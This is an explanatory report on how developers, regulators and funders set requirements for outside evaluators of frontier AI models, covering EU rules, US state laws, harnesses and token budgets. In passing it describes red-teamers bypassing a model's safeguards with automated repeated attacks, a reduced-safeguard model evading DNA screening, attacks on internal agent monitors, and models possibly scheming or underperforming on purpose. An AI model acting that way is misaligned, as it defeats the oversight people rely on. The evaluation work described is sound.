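# How AI developers and funders pass evaluation requirements to outside evaluators

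## What work do outside evaluators do, and for whom?

Developers, the companies that build large AI models, test their models before release, and sometimes during training, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also check whether a model's protections hold up under attack and whether the model deceives the people it works for. Developers do much of this testing in-house. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has also let outside organisations test its models before release, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with outside organisations too. An external evaluator is any firm, nonprofit or government institute outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence.

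Most of this work helps the developer decide whether and how to release a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision, after which the developer often publishes results in a "system card", a report that accompanies the new model. Governments are also customers. Some run their own testing institutes, and the European Commission buys evaluation work by tender.

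### The basic terms

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, has one called the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions about practical laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio (2026) gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every human expert who had taken the test. The score doesn't show whether the released model would help someone who asked the same questions with bad intentions. That depends on its safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and refusals that limit what it will do.

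Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) red-teamed GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack pattern that extracted forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the experts then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that kept applying the pattern after the safeguards blocked a request.

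Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance a model can produce. A model that fails with a vague prompt and a small budget may succeed with a clearer prompt and more time. In one UK AISI hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at that point. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have made the model look much weaker. Not every test needs maximum elicitation, however. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, asks for elicitation only to the level that matters for what the test measures.

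The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. OpenAI says a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler setup. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability, when the harness preserved the relevant context as a run grew longer. The effect varies by test. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on SecureBio's hardest knowledge questions both with and without the Codex harness.

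A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and ran its question sets on the newer one. Developers often keep training a model after they hand over a checkpoint, so a result applies to the released model only to the extent that it resembles the checkpoint tested.

The phrase "reduced-safeguard model" covers two different things. A developer can turn off the filters around a model but keep its training to refuse harmful requests, or it can supply a "helpful-only" model, which SecureBio calls "railfree" and which answers any request, including harmful ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of version can matter. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA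 to order. The version closest to release refused, while the railfree version found a known but impractical way past one commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts. A report that says only "safeguards off" therefore omits which kind of model was tested, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

### What developers hand over

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside work into independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject experts.

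In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, these tests covered long stretches of autonomous work, laboratory planning, offensive hacking and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend). OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions of the model with and without safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because deliberate underperformance on a test may be visible only there.

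In a methodology review, outsiders assess a developer's test procedure without running tests themselves. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI was worried that a malicious user could train the model into something dangerous, so it did that retraining itself and asked outsiders, including the nonprofit METR, to criticise the procedure. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that a reviewer who runs nothing cannot catch errors that emerge only when the test runs.

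Expert probing relies on the judgement of people who know the field. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biologists a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own scenarios. The biologists then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the biologists were judging how useful the answers were, not trying to break a particular safeguard.

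OpenAI's list leaves out two kinds of work that had become important by 2026. One is safeguard red-teaming, like the UK AISI attack on GPT-5.5. Such testing can also cover protections the public never sees. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR later took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

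The other kind of work is embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced such an arrangement in September 2026, under which evaluators can observe a model during training and question employees directly. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argued the same month that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development.

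### Who the evaluators are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of the Alignment Research Center and took its present name in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free tokens from them.

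Apollo Research specialises in evaluating AI models for scheming. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024, and in 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

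SecureBio covers biology. Irregular covers hacking and supplies capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Forum members wrote the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent tests.

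UK AISI runs cyber ranges and attacks safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI works with both institutes, and together they have written guidance on reading evaluation logs.

The field is small, and the same evaluators work for competing developers. METR has worked with five of them, and Irregular has run hacking tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A mistake in one evaluator's setup can therefore affect several companies.

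### Why developers use them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, gives three purposes for outside work. Evaluators can confirm that the developer's own tests support its conclusions, study the same question with different methods, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example on specialised or classified subjects, where it may have neither the data nor the people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds the practical reason that outside partners offer more varied test environments than the company could build alone. OpenAI also mentions protection against "self-confirmation" and says it hopes outside testing will build trust in its safety work.

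These purposes can conflict. A developer that is short of staff in the weeks before a release needs a contractor who will carry out its plan, while one that wants an independent check needs someone who is free to reject the plan. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides the infrastructure. The more exactly a developer specifies a test, the less of that freedom the evaluator has, though some requirements, such as keeping test machines off the internet, restrict it little or not at all.

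### The chain from law to prompt

A requirement is a condition that an evaluation must satisfy, and it usually passes through several hands:

law, pledge or grant → developer or funder → external evaluator → subcontractor or individual tester → the prompt that the tested model reads

A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the part of the European Commission's tender for technical assistance on AI safety that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As lead contractor, FAR.AI passes the Commission's requirements on to the members that write the tests. One of these members, SecureBio, will spend three years supplying existing tests, building new ones and measuring how human experts perform on them.

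People near the bottom of the chain often have little say over the requirements passed down to them. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international test of AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for the test, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenyan staff running the models.

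The prompt belongs in the chain because an engineer's knowledge of which systems are off limits can guide the model only if it is included in the prompt. In the 2026 hacking tests that reached real outside systems, Anthropic's prompt stated incorrectly that the model had no internet access, while OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI had not told its agents explicitly how they could use the open internet.

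Evaluators also place requirements on developers. SecureBio asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and says so in its public report if it considers its access inadequate. In the other direction, OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex.

### Requirements and targets

A target is a measurable level that an evaluation must reach, such as a number of attempts or a token budget. "Give the model 100 million tokens" is a target, whereas "run the test on machines with no route to the internet" is a requirement. The International Network's guide includes the requirement that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model should use separate, non-overlapping sets of questions for adjusting prompts and for reporting results. The suggested split of 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustment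 and 20 to 30% for the final test is a target, which the Network calls a rule of thumb.

An evaluator can meet a target without meeting the requirement behind it. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's strongest performance and specifies a budget of 100 million tokens. In the UK AISI test, performance was still rising at that point, so an evaluator who used the whole budget would have fulfilled the contract without finding the model's limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound. Targets are still attractive because a client can check a number far more easily than a phrase like "strongest credible performance".

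### Why an evaluator is not necessarily an auditor

News coverage and company statements often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably. METR objected to this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a note online by November 2024. METR wrote that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and called that early work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones it tested.

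For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had in earlier evaluations. An audit also differs from an evaluation in what it examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a rigorous outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices, a much wider subject than one model's abilities. Even a very good measurement of a model's knowledge of virology doesn't show whether the company follows its own safety rules.

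In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, assessing practices is an auditor's job, so a company that hired an evaluator only to run capability tests might not have kept the promise.

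## Who sets the requirements that evaluators must meet?

Developers set most of the requirements that evaluators must meet, within the limits of laws and public promises. Legislators and regulators have specified when a developer needs outside scrutiny and, in a few places, how much access or time the outsiders should get. They have written far less about the tests themselves, and their rules don't cover how many attempts to give a model or which computers it must not be able to reach.

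### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that stem from those models' capabilities. Independent experts wrote the Code to explain how, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Others have to prove compliance some other way.

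In April 2026 the Code's signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares models from eight companies with the Code's rules on outside testing. Four of those companies (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) were not on the April 2026 list of signatories.

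The Act's duties for these developers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now request information or access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and request that it withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as the preferred first step, so much of the pressure on a developer may come through those talks.

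The key sentence for evaluators in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is in an appendix to the safety chapter: "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, so one model may need an outside hacking test but no outside biology test. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

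A developer can skip the outside test for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not pose materially different risks, score higher on quick benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), or have known features that would make it riskier. A flagship model that hacks much better than its predecessor shouldn't qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version might. The developer makes this comparison itself, and the Code doesn't require that an outsider has tested the reference model.

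A developer can also go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and fails to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception could matter a good deal because the field is so small. The Code sets no minimum fee or notice period for the search, so a developer might still qualify if every evaluator turned down its call because the terms were poor. In either case, the developer has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

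#### Who counts as qualified and independent

Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. If they need confidential material, they must agree to protect it. The Code suggests that expertise might mean a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published and widely used test method, or three years of relevant work.

Independence means having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and being free from its control when reaching conclusions. Paying a fee doesn't obviously create financial dependence, and the Code sets no share of income above which it would. METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies. If a small firm earns most of its revenue from one developer, the two companies have to decide for themselves whether it counts as independent. The developer must explain its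 choice of evaluator to the AI Office, but the European Commission ties that explanation to the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality.

#### What "adequate" access and time mean

The Code's list of what evaluators may need includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal activations, raw outputs and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), training data and earlier test results. They need enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

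But the developer has to provide only "adequate" amounts of all this, and the Code's glossary doesn't define "adequate". It does define "appropriate", as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition helps only once someone has decided what the assessment is meant to find out.

Time is the only resource for which the Code gives a number. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only six weekdays, but this doesn't establish a breach. The 20 days are an example, and they cover designing a test and analysing the results as well as running it. SecureBio had already built its question sets, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the Code. An evaluator that wants 20 days with the model itself needs to have that written into its contract.

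The first draft, as described in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release and named the AI Office itself as a possible tester. A later industry response in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to giving evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that practice in the field was still evolving and that developers normally gave access to selected assessors under strict conditions. The objection has some merit, since deep access to an unreleased model creates a risk of theft. The final wording lets developers weigh that risk case by case, so evaluators have no fixed entitlement to rely on.

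#### How strong a test has to be

The Code is stricter about quality. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility. Elicitation must be at least state of the art. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products.

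These requirements depend on a document that the developer writes, because the relevant "misuse actors" come from the developer's risk scenarios. A scenario about a lone amateur and one about a well-funded criminal group call for different budgets, tools and staff. An evaluator who hasn't seen the scenario can't know which attacker to match. The Code's list of information for evaluators doesn't mention the scenario, although the list is not exhaustive.

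After release, the developer must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer chooses how many evaluators and must publish its selection criteria. The Code also indirectly sets conditions for evaluators. The developer promises not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, provided that they don't intentionally disrupt the service, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and that they handle user data and disclosure properly. An evaluator who breaks these conditions loses this protection but does not breach the Code, which binds only its signatories.

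### When the Commission appoints the evaluator

The European Commission can also arrange its own tests of a model, and the law then places duties directly on the evaluator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, sets the terms for independent experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

These experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep sensitive information confidential and maintain suitable security. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer concerned or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but many experienced evaluators have worked for several developers, so the experience that makes a firm attractive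 under the Code could count against it here. The developer may object to the Commission's choice, and the Commission may dismiss an expert if serious doubts arise about their independence.

The regulation also sets stricter access requirements for developers. A formal request must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access, and it can set minimum connection speeds to the model. Access may extend to source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Evaluators appointed by the Commission can work from a written decision that specifies their access, whereas those hired by the developer receive a promise of adequate access.

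Experts may come from an open call, a standing list, the AI Act's scientific panel or ordinary public procurement. In the AI safety tender that FAR.AI's consortium won in part, the Commission was a buyer as well as a regulator, so it could make the specification as exact as it liked. The regulation's chapter on experts covers who they are and what they may see, but leaves the form of their results to the call or contract.

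### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" when they release a new model.

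Neither provision sets a minimum. On a plain reading, a developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could meet the reporting duty by disclosing that fact. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases.

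New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same two provisions on third parties as California's law. One difference that may matter is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" outside assessment, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

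Neither law imposes duties on evaluators. In New York, developers pay the fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The New York Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for a harm. That provision doesn't mention evaluators, but a developer could try to use it against one whose test went wrong. In both states, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as "deployment", so sending a checkpoint to an outside tester doesn't by itself trigger the publication duties.

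Illinois is the exception. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

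The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor more explicit instructions than any of the other state rules. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It must produce a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also cover any material deviations, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the staff involved, and include a detailed assessment of internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may restrict copying or note-taking.

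Even so, the Act mainly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it doesn't name any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If no accepted standard for auditing AI developers emerges by 2028, each developer and its auditor will have to agree on one. The Act fines developers that fail to have the audit done, but not auditors who do it badly.

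The Illinois audit checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, so an auditor doesn't have to test a model. If a developer commits in its framework to an outside hacking test before each release, the auditor can check whether the test happened, but the audit requirement doesn't make a developer run such a test if it hasn't committed to one.

### Company frameworks and pledges

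California, New York and Illinois require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the wording of those frameworks matters more than it used to. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general will be able to seek a fine when a developer doesn't comply.

Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they can be fined for breaking them. Suppose one developer commits to giving an independent team 20 working days with every new model, and another commits to seeking outside input where appropriate. If the first allows only 15 days, it has broken its framework. The second could allow two days and argue that it had complied. New York's Act discourages vagueness by requiring detail, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. An evaluator negotiating with either company could use a published commitment only if it was specific enough to quote.

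In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a pledge in a White House document. It promises an "auditor or evaluator" but does not specify whether a company will pay for months of reading internal records or a week of testing one model. Developers had already accepted outside evaluation in principle in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, so the newer element is the focus on a company's safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, although a signatory that copied it into its published framework would bring it under the state laws.

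Some federal requirements are not public. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for vetting models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text and that only a select group of companies would see it. Because the framework is secret, an outside evaluator can't use the government's criteria as a template or check its own work against them. US CAISI also tests models under agreements with individual developers, some of which it has renegotiated to reflect new government priorities. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations under these agreements, including tests of models that remain unreleased.

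### What the contract has to settle

A client hiring someone for skilled work normally specifies what it wants delivered, how good it must be and who decides whether to accept it. The public rules cover some of these points better than others.

| Rule | What the outsider must deliver | Quality standard | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluation results; the developer passes on a report if one is available | Validity, reproducibility and state-of-the-art elicitation | The developer, whose account the AI Office can question |
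| EU rules for Commission experts | An evaluation, in no set form | Independence and security rules, but no test method | The Commission |
| California and New York | Nothing; the developer summarises outside involvement | None | Nobody in particular |
| Illinois | A signed audit report with seven required elements | Unnamed auditing standards and best practices | No acceptance step; pay can't depend on the findings |

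The Code's requirements are strongest on quality and Illinois's on deliverables, but neither set would work as a contract. Even where the Code gives exact numbers, the developer and evaluator need to agree on how to apply them. A developer must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission. If the sampling rule covers outside tests, as it appears to, the two parties have to agree in advance on who keeps the records and who picks the samples.

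When a developer needs an outside hacking test to meet the Code, the public text requires it to find an independent evaluator with the right expertise, hand over the model version with the fewest safeguards, and allow perhaps 20 business days. The developer and evaluator then have to agree on the number of attempts, the token budget, the harness, the kind of attacker to imitate, and when the work is finished.

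They also have to decide how to isolate the test. The Code's appendix on evaluations calls for "appropriate security measures" when testers get deeper access, but the danger it identifies there is to the model's security. Another appendix lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of finding out. None of these provisions expressly requires an evaluator to keep a hacking test off the open internet, or to stop the run when the model starts attacking a stranger's computer.

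## How is a requirement turned into instructions an evaluator can follow?

If a developer asks for an outside evaluation of whether its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, two competent evaluators could run very different tests. One might give the model two days to take over a well-defended company network, while the other might give it an hour to solve a set of hacking puzzles. Before testing starts, someone has to decide what the result should show, which version of the model to use, what tools and safeguards it will have, how much it can spend, what counts as success and what the report will contain.

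### What counts as a serious attack

OpenAI starts from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

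That is much more specific than "a serious cyberattack", but an evaluator still can't tell from it what to build. The word "hardened" causes particular trouble, as two 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra show.

UK AISI tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model solved it in every completed run. Irregular's main test had 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

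A developer that asked both evaluators whether the model could break into a hardened target might have heard yes from one and no from the other, and both could be right, because "hardened" can mean different things. UK AISI's network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching or responding, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The developer has to decide which meaning of "hardened" its framework needs and tell the evaluator.

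### The rest of the specification

UK AISI had to settle several other points for Zero Energy. It disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public product. Each model worked from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, with network access but no login details. The model's only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator account for the company's research systems. This matched the part of OpenAI's threshold about acting on a high-level goal, and success was easy to check because the model either had the password data or didn't.

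The starting point didn't work as planned because a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes UK AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what a model can do once an attacker has a foothold, a narrower question than UK AISI had set out to answer. UK AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

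The scoring rule can change the answer just as much. The Last Ones, an earlier UK AISI cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. That is halfway if the score counts steps, but zero if it counts only finished attacks, because Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Similarly, on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average but at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

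An evaluator also needs to know how many answers the model may submit and whether to tell the model if each one is correct. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of both on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated submissions raised scores by about 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by about 9 points when they didn't. Feedback seems fair in many hacking tests, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked. It is harder to justify when the test is meant to represent someone asking about a subject they don't understand.

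### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published advice on many of these choices in May 2026, in the playbook for outside evaluations. It recommends that evaluators start with the claim they hope to support, then choose a harness that suits it.

| Claim | Harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task when the setup draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The harness, tools, guidance, budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a credible test of the claim |
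| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
| The safeguards are sufficient against an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by a defined type of attacker | The behaviour and safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

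The request to find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack belongs in the first row. If the developer wants to know whether the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, the second row applies, and a harness tailored to the new model would spoil the comparison. OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as an example of a good fixed setup. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the estimates it publishes together. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models.

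The playbook doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, so an evaluator that studies scheming will get less help from the playbook. OpenAI says more work is needed on how harnesses affect those tests.

For capability tests, OpenAI mainly advises evaluators to avoid setups that hold the model back. On long tasks, the harness may need to summarise earlier work so that the model doesn't lose track of it, a technique called compaction. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. For safeguard tests, it also warns against exaggerating the danger, which can happen when a test gives the attacker an unrealistic budget.

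OpenAI says it gives evaluators more specific guidance on maximum elicitation, but the playbook doesn't include it. The company asks for a Codex baseline, which it calls a "common floor", to test each model through an interface people are likely to use, not only a stripped-down one. Evaluators can still add their own harnesses.

OpenAI recommends that reports include the following, subject to security and confidentiality:

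- the type of claim: a comparison, an estimate of the model's upper limit or a test of safeguards
- enough about the tasks for readers to understand which skills or failures they test
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where relevant
- how the evaluator elicited the result, and how closely the test matched the broader claim
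- how the evaluator checked for problems such as cheating on the scoring or awareness of being tested, and how any confirmed cases affected the score

Irregular's public report on GPT-6 Astra shows why the list is useful. It names the test suites and gives success rates, but not the harness, the token budget or the number of attempts per challenge. Irregular may well have given OpenAI those details privately, but other readers can't tell whether the model failed the hardest challenges because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

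### How many tokens?

The playbook's main evidence on budgets is the UK AISI result of up to 59% better performance with 100 million tokens than with 10 million. That figure is the largest gain, not the average, and other tests respond very differently. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, compared typical published budgets with larger ones on a range of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in budget (tokens) | Average gain |
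|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

A client that demanded a huge token budget for every test would waste a lot of money, but hacking tests do seem to need one. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

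A requirement that gives only a total number of tokens is also incomplete, because the evaluator can divide the total in different ways. A total of 100 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested on The Last Ones finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten short attempts would probably all have failed, even though the evaluator had used the full 100 million.

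Fixed token budgets also go out of date. UK AISI estimates METR-style time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best recent models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a limit copied from last year's contract could hide much of this year's progress.

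UK AISI is therefore working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model stops solving harder tasks as the budget grows. A contract could apply the same idea by telling the evaluator to keep raising the budget until results level off or the money runs out. The second condition matters because results may never level off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required twice as large an increase in budget as the one before.

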